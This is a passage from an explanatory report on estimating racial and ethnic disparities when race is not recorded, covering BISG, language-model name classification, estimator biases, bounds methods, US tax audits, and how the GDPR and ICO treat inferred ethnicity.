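Large language models are trained on many texts that mention people's names along with their ethnicity, and they can classify a name without further training. In January 2026 Dasanaike tested six of them on 10,000 voters from Florida and 10,000 from North Carolina, with 2,500 from each of four groups in each state. Each model chose a group based on the voter's full name and county, while BISG used the surname and county. The table shows the share of each group's members in Florida that three of the methods identified correctly.

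| Florida voters | BISG | Gemini 3 Flash | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 86.8% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| Black | 48.8% | 81.7% | 43.1% |
| Hispanic | 88.8% | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| Asian | 48.5% | 72.8% | 40.5% |
| All four groups | 68.2% | 83.8% | 62.3% |

Google's Gemini 3 Flash identified far more Black and Asian voters than BISG did, while a small open model did worse than BISG, so the choice of model matters at least as much as the decision to use one. On a sample of 300 voters, accuracy ranged from 75.7% to 81.3% depending on how Dasanaike worded the request. Letting the models reason for longer helped in Florida but not consistently in North Carolina.

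The comparison somewhat overstates the language models' advantage. When Gemini had only the surname and county, as BISG did, its accuracy in Florida fell to 76.0%, so about half of its lead came from first names. The equal-sized groups also put BISG at a disadvantage, because its county figures correctly indicate that most people in a typical Florida county are not Asian. On a random sample of 1,000 people from Lee and Velez's data, about 65% of whom were white, Gemini scored 90.4%, only six points above BISG. Gemini's training data may also have included information about some of these officials, and some of the answers from North Carolina's voter roll, which is freely available online. Florida's roll is less likely to have been included, because people have to request it.

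For an audit, a language model's bigger drawback is that it returns a label instead of a calibrated probability. To get around this, Chasalow and colleagues asked Gemini for surnames typical of each group, kept 1,000 per group, and used embeddings to cluster voters' names by their similarity to the lists. They then compared how common each cluster was in each area with the census figures for that area. If a cluster is common wherever many Hispanic people live and rare elsewhere, people with those names are probably Hispanic. The census figures thus correct the lists, which can be inaccurate. Only 17% of the Florida voters with a name on the Asian list were Asian, partly because the list included Lee.

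This method, ℓBISG, nearly matched ordinary BISG for white voters in both states and for Hispanic voters in Florida, without using a census table of surnames. Ordinary BISG was better for Black and Asian voters.

### Why BISG travels badly to Europe

BISG needs an official table of surnames by race, which hardly any country outside the United States has. French and German official statistics also lack the other input, area figures by ethnicity. The census in England and Wales provides those figures, but not a comparable public table of surnames.

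Names in Europe also often fail to distinguish the groups an auditor cares about. A Turkish surname does not show whether a German family is Turkish or Kurdish. Many Black Britons of Caribbean descent have the same surnames as white Britons, and many Spanish Roma have names common throughout Spain. Like birthplace, names are better at revealing recent migration, especially from a country with a different language.

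Language models don't need a surname table, and Dasanaike mentions France as a country where they could be used in place of one. His tests in other countries suggest that the results would be uneven. Gemini correctly classified the religious sect of 64.3% of 3,500 voters sampled equally from seven sects on Lebanon's voter roll. It correctly identified 97.4% of Armenian Orthodox voters, whose names are distinctive, but only 12.2% of Roman Catholics, worse than random guessing. In India, it correctly identified whether 129 of 130 members of parliament belonged to a Scheduled Caste or a Scheduled Tribe, but they are public figures, so the answers may have been in its training data. It correctly classified 57% of village leaders in Rajasthan, with four categories to choose from.

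ℓBISG could in principle work in Britain, where area figures on ethnicity exist. Without them, the method needs lists of names that hardly anyone outside the group has. Chasalow and colleagues tested that version on the 1900 US census, using counts of all Asian residents but not of Chinese and Japanese people separately. They had removed every name that appeared on another group's list, yet only 19% of the people with a surname on the Chinese list were Chinese. A small minority in a large population is also the usual situation in Europe.

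European auditors would struggle to detect such errors without an equivalent of the American voter rolls and mortgage records. Unless a statistical office can supply group totals, someone would first have to collect names and self-reported ethnicity from a sample of people.

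## What inference errors do to a measured disparity

The invented lender approves 800 of 1,000 white applicants and 600 of 1,000 Black applicants, so its ratio of 0.75 fails the four-fifths rule. Suppose an auditor does not know the applicants' races, so she labels each one Black or white using their name and address. Of the people she labels Black, 74% are Black, and of those she labels white, 90% are white. These labels are slightly more accurate than those Xin and colleagues obtained for North Carolina voters. Suppose also that her mistakes have nothing to do with who gets a loan.

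| | Labelled Black | Labelled white |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 925 (555 approved) | 75 (45 approved) |
| White applicants | 325 (260 approved) | 675 (540 approved) |
| Everyone with the label | 1,250 (815 approved) | 750 (585 approved) |
| Measured approval rate | 65.2% | 78.0% |

The measured gap is 12.8 points instead of 20, and the measured ratio is 0.84, so the lender now passes. With labels like these, a lender fails the audit only if its true ratio is below about 0.70.

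### Each measured group is a mixture

The approval rate for people labelled Black is an average of the true rates of everyone who received that label, weighted by how many of them belong to each group. Here it is 0.74 × 60% + 0.26 × 80%, or 65.2%. With two groups, and mistakes unrelated to the outcome, the whole effect comes down to one multiplication:

measured gap = true gap × (share of Black labels that are right + share of white labels that are right − 1)

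The multiplier for this auditor is 0.74 + 0.90 − 1, or 0.64, so she measures a 20-point gap as 12.8 points. If both shares were 50%, the multiplier would be zero and she would measure no gap, however large the real one was. An auditor who knows the two shares can divide 12.8 by 0.64 to recover the 20 points. To know the shares, she needs the self-reported race of at least some applicants, and the correction works only if her mistakes are unrelated to approval.

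Xin and colleagues derive the same result for regressions that use inferred race as a category, the kind of test Colorado's draft insurance rule would require. The coefficient for each label is a weighted mixture of the true effects of all the groups whose members received it. Where most people are white, many of those wrongly given a minority label are also white, and they pull the minority estimates towards the white one. The researchers prove that misclassification cannot widen the overall spread between groups if each label is given to the right number of people and the errors between any two groups balance. For example, as many white people must be labelled Black as Black people are labelled white. Their own data meet these conditions only roughly, since the method labelled 140,072 Black voters white and 82,036 white voters Black.

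### When the errors follow the decisions

Auditors usually estimate race from an address, and lenders may decide by address too, or by something that goes with it, such as income. The mistakes are then related to the outcome, and the effect on the gap depends on how the auditor uses the probabilities. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, analysed two ways of doing it. The threshold estimator gives each person a label if one group's probability exceeds a cut-off, such as 50% or 80%, drops everyone else, and compares the labelled groups. The weighted estimator keeps everyone and counts each person towards each group in proportion to the probability:

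estimated approval rate of group r = Σ (probability that person i belongs to r × outcome of i) ÷ Σ (probability that person i belongs to r)

The outcome is 1 if the lender approved the person and 0 if it did not.

Two versions of the lender can have the same true approval rates, 80% for white applicants and 60% for Black applicants. One decides by district, as before, and approves 90% of applications from Northside and 50% from Southside. The other ignores the district, but its loan officers approve white and Black applicants at the true rates wherever they live. In both cases, three quarters of Northside's applicants are white and three quarters of Southside's are Black. The auditor has only the applicants' addresses and uses a cut-off of 50%, so she labels everyone in Northside white and everyone in Southside Black.

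| | True gap | Threshold estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender decides by district | 20 points | 40 points | 20 points |
| Officers favour white applicants | 20 points | 10 points | 5 points |

The labels are correct for three quarters of applicants at both lenders. Mixing the groups would by itself halve the measured gap to 10 points, as it does for the lender with biased officers. For the lender with the district rule, the labels sort applicants by district, just as the lender does. The Black applicants whom the auditor labels white live in Northside, where most applications succeed, and the white applicants whom she labels Black live in Southside, where half fail. The threshold estimate therefore measures the gap between districts, which is twice the gap between races.

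The weighted estimate is correct for the district rule but misses three quarters of the gap when officers discriminate face to face. It gives all the residents of a district the same probabilities, so it cannot register any difference in how the lender treats Black and white neighbours. Chen and colleagues prove that its error has only this one source. In a large sample, the error in a group's estimated rate is

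− (average covariance between belonging to the group and the outcome, among people with the same proxies) ÷ (the group's share of the population)

For the biased officers, the covariance for white applicants within each district is 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.20, or 0.0375. White applicants are half of the pool, so dividing by 0.5 puts their estimated approval rate 7.5 points too low, at 72.5%. The same calculation puts the estimated Black rate 7.5 points too high, at 67.5%. More data would not reduce these errors, because the formula gives the error that remains at any sample size.

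Inference errors can also overstate a disparity. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a lender approves 70% of the advantaged group and 80% of the disadvantaged group in a rich neighbourhood, and 20% and 30% respectively in a poor one. The advantaged group makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one. The disadvantaged group has the higher approval rate in each neighbourhood, but its overall rate is 10 points lower because more of its members live where the lender refuses most people. The threshold estimate of this gap is 46 points, and the weighted estimate, calculated with the same formula as before, is about 18. So the weighted estimator understates a disparity when the disadvantaged group does worse than its neighbours, and overstates it when the group does better.

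Errors in inferring race do not bias the measured disparity if people with the same proxies have the same chance of approval whatever their race. This is always true when a model uses only information that the auditor also used to estimate race. If the model also uses income and the auditor's estimate does not, it is unlikely to be true, because neighbours of different races often have different incomes.

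Chen and colleagues then tested both estimators on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which record race. The public files omit names, so they estimated race from the census tract alone. The threshold estimator overstated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black and Hispanic applicants, and the error grew as the cut-off rose from 50% to 80% and 90%. The 50% cut-off excluded 6.5% of applicants and the 90% cut-off excluded 63%, and those who remained lived in the most segregated areas, where incomes and approval rates differ most. The weighted estimator understated the same gaps, because most people lived in tracts where lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. For Asian applicants, who are less segregated, the threshold estimator overstated the gap in some cases and understated it in others, while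 the weighted estimator understated it only slightly.

These results help explain why the car lenders' trade association found in 2014 that estimated race exaggerates disparities, and why that finding doesn't apply to every method. They also don't justify a low cut-off. The 50% rule did better on the mortgage data only because two errors happened to offset each other, and an auditor without self-reported race can't know whether that will happen again. LinkedIn uses probabilities instead of labels, but Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that errors in BISG can still affect its final figures, and they leave calibrating BISG for LinkedIn's members to future work.

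A company that corrects its system using estimated race has the same problem. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves, with counterexamples, that equal outcomes across inferred groups do not in general mean equal outcomes across the true groups. Suppose the lender adjusts its rules until it approves 70% of applications in each district, while its officers still approve white applicants 20 points more often than Black applicants in the same district. The threshold and weighted estimates of the disparity both fall to zero, but the lender approves 77.5% of white applicants and 62.5% of Black applicants.

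### Insurance premiums in North Carolina

Xin and colleagues measured both shrinkage and exaggeration of disparities in one dataset. They used BIFSG to label 1.85 million voters, all of whom held driving licences and lived in the 100 North Carolina ZIP codes with the most voters. They collected average monthly car insurance premiums, based on up to six insurers, from a comparison website. The premiums are for a standard driver with a clean record and good credit who buys the minimum legal cover for a 2017 Honda Accord. The researchers assigned each voter the average premium for their ZIP code, age group and gender.

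The table shows which voters BIFSG labelled Black or white.

| Self-reported group | Voters labelled Black | Voters labelled white |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 280,480 | 140,072 |
| White | 82,036 | 1,126,267 |
| Hispanic | 3,983 | 12,409 |
| Asian | 1,836 | 6,533 |
| Other | 11,346 | 22,671 |
| Total | 379,681 | 1,307,952 |

The researchers compared each group's premiums with those of white voters in three ways. They first used the race that voters reported, then the race that BIFSG inferred. For the third, they calculated what the inferred gap would be if misclassification only mixed the groups. They replaced each voter's premium with the average for the voter's reported race, then compared the groups by inferred race.

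| Monthly premium above white voters' | By reported race | Mixing alone | By inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

The middle figure for Black voters follows from the two tables. Averaging the reported-race gaps over everyone labelled Black puts that group $2.08 above the true white average. Averaging them over everyone labelled white puts that group $0.37 above it, mostly because of the 140,072 Black voters among them. The difference is $1.71, about a third less than the true gap.

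An auditor would have measured a gap of $3.42, twice the mixing figure and 29% above the true gap. Premiums in this dataset vary by ZIP code, and so do BIFSG's errors, because the method tends to assign people to the locally dominant group. Across the 100 ZIP codes, every 100 Black voters above the number predicted from statewide proportions came with about 122 additional people labelled Black. The labels therefore follow premiums more closely than race does, just as they follow approvals more closely when the invented lender decides by district. The errors were still related to premiums after the researchers allowed for each ZIP code's racial make-up, income, poverty and unemployment.

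Standard statistical controls did not remove the exaggeration. After controlling for age group and gender, the gap for Black voters was $2.55 by reported race and $3.26 by inferred race. Adding controls for local income, poverty and unemployment reduced these gaps to $1.74 and $2.27. With all these controls, the reported and inferred gaps for the other groups agreed to within six cents. A regulator who ran such a test could get three groups nearly right and overstate the gap for Black voters, the largest minority, by about 30%, without being able to tell from the output which estimate was wrong.

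The premiums are local averages for a hypothetical driver, so race can affect them only through where people live and their age and gender. The study is therefore a good test of errors that follow location, though probably an extreme one. If an insurer's staff also treated individual Black customers worse than their white neighbours, the mixing effect would matter more and the inferred gap could easily be too small.

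### Bounds instead of one figure

An auditor who cannot tell which error is larger can report the full range of disparities consistent with the data. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) consider a lender's file and census data that nobody can join. Both contain names and addresses, but only the lender's file contains decisions and only the census contains race. They prove that these two sources do not determine a single disparity except under unrealistically strong conditions, and they show how to calculate the narrowest range that is certain to contain the true disparity.

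The lender that decides by district shows how the calculation works. Northside had 1,000 applicants, 250 of them Black, and the lender approved 900. The 100 it refused might all be Black or all be white, so it approved between 150 and 250 Black applicants there. Southside also had 1,000 applicants, 750 of them Black, and the lender approved 500. It approved between 250 and 500 Black applicants there, depending on whether it approved all of the white applicants or none. Altogether it approved between 400 and 750 of the 1,000 Black applicants, and the remaining 650 to 1,000 approvals went to white applicants, of whom there were also 1,000. The approval rate could therefore be as much as 60 percentage points higher for white applicants, or as much as 10 points higher for Black applicants.

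That range is too wide to be very useful, but a better proxy narrows it. If 95% of applicants in Northside were white and 95% in Southside were Black, with the same approvals in each district, the gap would have to be between 30 and 50 points in favour of white applicants. An auditor could then report a large disparity without assuming anything about how the lender treats applicants of different races in the same district. She would still have to assume that the applicants' racial make-up matches the figures she uses for each district. Kallus and colleagues also show how mild extra assumptions can narrow the range, and they tested the method on mortgage decisions and on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. They regard even a wide range as useful, because it shows the risk of relying on a single figure.

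*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a bank that knows its model and its customers' savings and occupations. A census table links occupation to ethnicity, so no one needs to guess a customer's ethnicity from a name. Britain publishes such tables, so the approach could work there even though BISG does not. In 25,000 simulated audits, the bounds always contained the true impact ratio. The average of all the possible ratios was less reliable. It was too low by only 0.01 across the simulations, but in individual cases it typically missed by around 0.4 in either direction, which is far too much to apply a four-fifths rule. The simulations also used only three yes-or-no variables, and the amount of computation grows very quickly as variables are added.

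### Using surnames to recover the gap

The weighted estimator assumes that race is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same surname and address. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) presents a method, BIRDiE, which instead assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. BIRDiE therefore allows race to affect the outcome directly, which is usually what an auditor suspects.

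In a hypothetical neighbourhood, 40% of people with one surname are Black, 10% of people with another are, and the rest are white. A lender approves 72% of applicants with the first surname and 78% of those with the second. If surname is related to approval only through race, 72 is 0.4 times the Black approval rate plus 0.6 times the white rate, and 78 is 0.1 times the Black rate plus 0.9 times the white rate. Solving the two equations gives approval rates of 60% for Black applicants and 80% for white applicants. A real dataset contains thousands of surnames and therefore many more equations than unknowns, so BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation) fits a statistical model that also lets the rates vary from place to place. "Instrumental" refers to the use of surname as what economists call an instrument.

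McCartan and colleagues tested it on a million North Carolina voters by estimating how much more often Black voters register as Democrats than white voters do.

| Method | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Self-reported race | 54.6 points |
| Weighted estimator | 24.1 points |
| Threshold estimator | 32.5 points |
| BIRDiE | 48.5 points |

All three estimates started from the same BISG probabilities, so they differ only because each method uses those probabilities differently. More precise addresses barely improved any of the results. The researchers conclude that auditors should care more about whether the probabilities are well calibrated than about how often the most likely label is right, the figure software vendors tend to advertise. Chasalow and colleagues also think BIRDiE's assumption is often more credible than the weighted estimator's.

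Party registration is a favourable test, though, because nobody decides a voter's party after reading the voter's name. BIRDiE's assumption fails if a recruiter rejects people for having Black-sounding surnames, which is one of the things a hiring audit most needs to detect. It can also fail if a racial category is too broad, as "Asian" is, because surname and outcome may then be related within the group. McCartan and colleagues suggest checking for this by sorting surnames into finer groups by origin. When they used nine groups, their estimates of party registration changed by an average of one percentage point, and by 3.6 points at most. They warn against adding first names without thought, because the names parents choose often reflect social class.

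A further difficulty with credit is that where people live can affect approval directly. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) suggests that this may be why an earlier simulation found bias in a similar method. BIRDiE handles this by estimating rates separately for each place. The 2025 paper's alternative is to estimate race from surnames alone, which avoids using addresses but makes the results less precise.

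### The American tax audits

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows what researchers can establish about a racial disparity without recorded race. The IRS selects returns for audit without knowing anyone's race. The researchers had about 148 million returns for the 2014 tax year, of which the IRS had audited 780,627, or 0.53%. They used BIFSG to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black.

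They used two estimators, one weighted and one linear, that err in opposite directions under conditions they could check. The linear estimator fits a straight line to audit rates as the probability of being Black rises from zero to one, and takes the line's rise as the gap. The weighted estimate is too low if Black taxpayers face more audits than other taxpayers with the same estimated probability. The linear estimate is too high if, within each race, people with higher probabilities face more audits. This could happen if, for example, Black Americans with distinctively Black names have lower incomes than other Black Americans. If both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

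The invented lenders show why the two estimates are useful together. When officers favour white applicants, the approval rate falls from 75% in Northside to 65% in Southside as the probability of being Black rises from 0.25 to 0.75. That is a 10-point drop over half the probability range, so the linear estimate of the gap is 20 points, which is correct, while the weighted estimate is 5 points. When the lender decides by district, the linear estimate is 80 points and the weighted estimate is correct. A real lender probably does some of each, and its true gap would then lie between the two estimates.

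Treasury economists checked the two conditions by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina's voter rolls. Both conditions held in the matched data, and data from six other states gave similar results. The weighted estimate was that the IRS had audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The linear estimate of the gap was 1.34 points. By these estimates, Black taxpayers were between 2.9 and 4.7 times as likely as others to be audited. The sample is so large that the 95% confidence interval for the weighted estimate is only 0.81 to 0.82 points. Reporting that interval without the linear estimate would be misleading, because the weighted estimate is probably too low.

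Most of the disparity came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to lower-paid workers. The gap among these claimants was 1.96 to 2.90 points. The researchers used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers to simulate different ways of choosing whom to audit. Targeting wrongly claimed credits led to more audits of Black claimants, while targeting total unpaid tax led to fewer. The disparity thus appears to stem largely from a policy choice about which errors to pursue.

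The researchers could find the method's limits only because they had some self-reported data. Among taxpayers who did not claim the credit, the estimated range was 0.10 to 0.18 points, but they could not confirm that the upper figure was a true limit, and in the matched North Carolina records the actual gap was slightly above it. The upper estimate may also not be a true limit for people with high incomes. Kallus and colleagues' bounds, which need no such conditions, were too wide to show even whether Black taxpayers faced more audits or fewer. The narrower range is more useful, but it depends on North Carolina's voters resembling taxpayers elsewhere in the relevant ways. A separate working paper has since used matched data on race and found the same disparity among residents of certain subsidised apartments.

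### What an auditor can still conclude

An auditor using inferred race can often establish the direction of a disparity and sometimes its minimum size. This requires knowing how the organisation makes its decisions. If loan officers meet applicants, and there is good reason to think white applicants do at least as well as Black applicants with similar names and addresses, the weighted gap is a minimum. A lender that fails the four-fifths rule on that measure would fail it by at least as much if everyone's race were known. If a formula makes the decisions from the same information the auditor used to infer race, the weighted estimate should be about right, and a threshold estimate will probably be too high.

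She learns much less from a pass. The lender in the opening example passed with a ratio of 0.84 when the true figure was 0.75, and in the version with biased officers it would pass on the weighted measure with a ratio of 0.93. Comparisons over time are no more reliable. If a bank replaced a rule based on districts with officers who favoured white applicants, the weighted gap could fall from 20 points to 5 while Black applicants were just as badly off as before.

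For these reasons, fixed cut-offs, including those in the four-fifths rule and Colorado's draft, are poorly suited to inferred data. A range from two estimators is easier to defend, as is a single figure with a test of how far the assumptions could fail. Either is much stronger if the auditor can obtain self-reported race for some of the people affected, which is the only way to check the direction of the errors. Elzayn and colleagues needed millions of matched records partly because tax audits are rare. A lender that refuses 30% of its applicants would need far fewer.

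## Whether an inferred characteristic is itself protected data

American credit rules stop a car lender from asking about race but not from estimating it. European law is broader, because Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of data "revealing" racial or ethnic origin, whether an organisation asked for the data, bought them or calculated them. It is unclear from the text whether a guess about someone's origin counts as "revealing" it.

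The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on what EU law means, considered whether inferred characteristics are protected data in three judgments between 2022 and 2024. None of them concerned ethnicity or an audit, but they leave a European auditor little chance of avoiding Article 9 by inferring characteristics she is not allowed to ask about.

### A partner's name

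Lithuania required the heads of bodies that receive public money to declare their private interests, including those of a spouse, cohabitee or partner, and its ethics authority published most of each declaration online. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* recounts that the authority sanctioned one such head, known in the case as OT, for filing no declaration, and that he went to court in Vilnius. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), that court asked the CJEU whether publishing a partner's name amounts to processing special category data. The name is not sensitive in itself, but a reader can usually deduce both partners' sexual orientation from it.

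Article 9 could be read as excluding inferred data about health or sexual orientation. It covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, beliefs or union membership, but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation. "Revealing" fits information that someone has to work out, while "concerning" suggests a more direct link. The CJEU acknowledged the difference but gave it no legal effect, partly because the GDPR's definition of health data uses "reveal". It also reasoned that letting organisations freely process data that indirectly disclose sensitive facts would undermine the high level of protection the GDPR is meant to provide. Publishing the names therefore counted as processing special category data.

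Article 9 covers data "revealing" ethnic origin but data "concerning" sexual orientation, the characteristic at issue in OT's case. The wording therefore supports covering inferred ethnicity more strongly than it supported the argument that succeeded there. But the CJEU tied its answer to publication on a website that anyone could read, and sexual orientation is easy to deduce from a partner's name. The court did not have to decide how weak an inference could be and still bring data under Article 9.

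### Browsing records

*Meta Platforms and Others* (2023) concerned data that a company collects but does not publish. Facebook's operator used cookies and similar tools to record its users' visits to other websites and apps, linked the records to their accounts and sold personalised advertising. Germany's competition authority objected in 2019, and a German court asked the CJEU whether Article 9 applies when some of those sites relate to topics such as politics or health.

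The CJEU held that data fall under Article 9 of the GDPR if they can reveal sensitive information about the user or anyone else, whether or not the information is correct or the company is trying to obtain it. The Court reasoned that any processing of such data creates significant risks for people, whatever the stated purpose. An auditor's aim of reducing discrimination therefore does not take the processing outside Article 9.

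The CJEU also read the exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" strictly. Visiting a website does not make data public, and clicking a "Like" button does so only if the user has knowingly chosen to let an unlimited number of people see the data. An auditor who collects names from public profiles would thus struggle to argue that the profile owners have made their ethnicity public, because they chose to publish only their names.

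The CJEU told the German court to determine whether the data "actually allow" sensitive information to be revealed, so a company can still argue that its data are too weak an indicator. However, Fiorentini (2024) notes in *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law* that if the company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the whole dataset falls under Article 9.

### Medicines bought for someone else

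The third case, the CJEU's *ND v DR* (2024), is better known as *Lindenapotheke*, after the German pharmacy involved. Its owner had sold medicines on Amazon since 2017, and a rival pharmacist asked the courts to stop the sales until customers could consent in advance to the use of their health data. Customers entered their name, delivery address and details of the product. The German Federal Court of Justice doubted whether the orders were health data, because the medicines needed no prescription and so a customer might well have been buying them for someone else.

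The CJEU decided that customers' medicine orders from a pharmacy were health data. The court held that data qualify if they can reveal a person's health through "an intellectual operation involving collation or deduction", and an order links a medicine, and so the conditions it treats, to a name and address. The court did not require certainty that the customer would take the medicine, and held that some likelihood of it was enough. The pharmacist could still process them under one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR, such as explicit consent.

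Advocate General Szpunar, the Court's adviser, had recommended the opposite. He would have considered how certain a conclusion the data support, given the context and who holds them. He thought that pharmacy orders allow only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions, and that a consent requirement could backfire by prompting buyers to disclose whom the medicine was for. He also warned that a broad rule could cover much of the data that online shops collect, including clues to racial or ethnic origin, and make ordinary sales complicated and costly. Fiorentini prefers Szpunar's test, and suggests that under the Court's approach even data about buying a book on a politician could count as sensitive.

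The CJEU did not say how probable an inference must be for the data to be protected. The uncertainty in that case was about who would take the medicines, not what they were for. With a surname, the link between the clue and the characteristic is itself uncertain, and its strength varies by name, with Garcia, for example, being a much stronger clue than Smith.

In *Lindenapotheke*, the CJEU also held that national law may let a company sue a competitor for breaching the GDPR. A German maker of recruitment software might therefore sue a rival for inferring applicants' ethnicity without a valid exception. Enforcement will vary between countries, because a Dutch court had refused in 2021 to let competitors bring such claims.

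### From surnames to group totals

If an auditor uses BISG, or a European equivalent, on the invented lender's 2,000 loan applications to estimate each applicant's probability of being Black, this is almost certainly processing of special category data under the three rulings. An estimate of 0.73 describes a named person's probable ethnic origin, so Article 9 applies even though the estimate is uncertain and may be wrong. Keeping the probability instead of a label, as LinkedIn does, improves the statistics but is unlikely to change the legal position. Prompt deletion can help a company in Colorado, but it doesn't avoid the GDPR, whose definition of processing includes using and erasing data.

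Lawyers can still dispute whether surnames are protected data before anyone uses them to infer ethnicity. On a literal reading of the rulings, many surnames can reveal ethnic origin by deduction, and the holder's intentions are irrelevant. Every payroll and customer list in the EU would then need an Article 9 exception, and many would not have one. Being a routine business record is no defence, because the pharmacist's order list was one too. The best reply is that an unanalysed list of names does not "actually allow" anyone's ethnicity to be revealed in the sense of the Meta judgment, at least where most of the names are weak clues. A list of people selected for their Turkish surnames would be harder to defend. The CJEU did not rule on either kind of list in these cases.

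The GDPR does not cover published totals that identify nobody, such as a statement that the lender approved about 80% of white and 60% of Black applicants. Totals for very small groups can still identify someone. If a branch had only one Black applicant and refused her, anyone who knows that she applied could learn her result from a table of approval rates by branch and ethnicity. An auditor who estimated each person's ethnicity to produce a total also needed a legal exception for those estimates, even if the GDPR does not cover the total itself.

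The auditor can sometimes avoid making individual estimates. For the lender that decides by district, she needs only the number of applications and approvals in each district and the share of applicants who were white. The lender approved 900 of 1,000 applications from Northside, where 75% of applicants were white, and 500 of 1,000 from Southside, where 25% were. The weighted estimate of the white approval rate is then (0.75 × 900 + 0.25 × 500) ÷ (0.75 × 1,000 + 0.25 × 1,000), or 80%, the same figure as before. If the lender sends only the district totals, the auditor has a good argument that she never processes data about anyone's ethnic origin. The method fails where BISG with addresses alone would fail, for instance if loan officers treat Black and white neighbours differently.

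### The British test

The UK GDPR has the same Article 9. British courts may take CJEU judgments made after 2020 into account but do not have to follow them. These include the OT ruling, which Panopticon's *Lawful processing conditions and special category data in the CJEU* (2022), a post on a British legal blog, described as case law "of a post-Brexit variety". In practice, most organisations look to the ICO for guidance.

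The ICO's test used to depend on how confidently a characteristic could be inferred. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO publishes new guidance on special category data*, information that someone could infer with "a reasonable degree of certainty" was special category data, but an "educated guess" was not. The article predicted that nobody would know where to draw the line between the two. BISG illustrates the difficulty because its probabilities range from near zero to near one.

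In April 2024, six months before *Lindenapotheke*, the ICO dropped certainty as a factor but maintained that its underlying policy had not changed. Under its current guidance, *What is special category data?*, an inference comes under Article 9 if the organisation intends to draw it, or intends to treat someone differently because of it, however confident the organisation is. Simply holding names or photographs on a customer database is not enough to bring them under Article 9. In the ICO's example, a person's post that they are at a place of worship is unlikely to be special category data by itself, but it becomes so if the platform infers the person's religion or picks advertisements on that basis.

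| Data | EU law after the three rulings | ICO guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Surnames that nobody uses to infer ethnicity | Disputed | Not special category data |
| Browsing records from which a company could deduce beliefs but does not | Special category data if they allow it | Probably not, unless they clearly reveal the beliefs |
| A deliberate estimate of ethnicity, right or wrong | Special category data | Special category data |

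The British test is easier to apply and solves the payroll problem. Its weakness is that the risk to people does not depend only on intentions. A company that holds revealing records but has no plans for them can lose them in a data breach, or be bought by a company that does have plans. The ICO partly covers this by asking organisations to consider fairness where outsiders could obviously infer something sensitive. The two systems give the same result for auditors, because an auditor who estimates ethnicity always intends to do so. The difference that matters to auditors is the UK's equality-monitoring condition, an exception they can use without asking for consent.

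### Duties to the people concerned

Once an estimate is special category data, the auditor needs both an ordinary legal basis under Article 6 and an Article 9 exception, just as she would if she had asked people for the information directly. In the EU the exception is usually consent, a national research law or, for some AI systems, the AI Act's bias-detection exception. Several of the recruitment companies in the ICO's audits had missed this requirement.

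People are also entitled to be told that their ethnicity is being inferred. If an employer collected applicants' names to process their applications and later decides to use them to estimate ethnicity, that is a new purpose, and Article 13 requires the employer to inform the applicants before it starts. Article 14 applies to an outside auditor who gets the records from the employer. The auditor must normally inform the applicants within a month, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Researchers with large datasets often rely on that exemption, and must make the information public instead.

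Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask an organisation for a copy of their data, and the EDPB's guidelines on access include inferred data in that right. An applicant could therefore discover that a company has estimated a 73% probability that she is Black. The possibility of such disclosures deters some companies from estimating race, but without a right of access, nobody outside a company could challenge an ethnicity estimate it kept hidden.

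The right to correction is harder to apply to a probability than to a fact. If a file lists a white applicant as Black, Article 16 entitles her to have the company correct it, but if the file gives her a 0.73 probability of being Black, that figure may be accurate for people with her name and address. European regulators took this view of a medical profile in their 2018 guidelines on profiling. If a surgery classes a patient as likely to develop heart disease, the classification is not necessarily inaccurate even if she never develops it, but she may add a statement to the record.

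Corrections can also distort an audit. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 0.73 probability of being Black, and 73 of them are, so the probabilities add up to the right number. If the 27 white applicants have the auditor change their figures to zero, and the Black applicants see no reason to write in, the total falls to 73 × 0.73, or about 53. The 27 corrected records are more accurate, but the group estimate is much worse. The auditor could avoid this by asking everyone to confirm or correct the estimate, which comes close to asking their race directly, or by recording corrections separately and using them to check the method.

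The GDPR lets national law exempt researchers from access and correction requests where these would seriously impair the research. It also does not require an auditor who no longer needs to identify people to keep their names just to answer later requests. Deleting names early is good for privacy, but it also prevents people from finding out which characteristics the auditor assigned to them.

The accuracy principle in Article 5 applies whether or not anyone complains. The ICO says that inferred data must be accurate and adequate for the purpose when organisations use it to influence how they deal with people. The same estimate can meet that standard for one use and fail it for another. An auditor who allows for BIFSG's errors might defend using it to measure a gap between groups, but it misses so many Black people that it would be a very poor basis for deciding who receives compensation.

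### The attempt to narrow the rule

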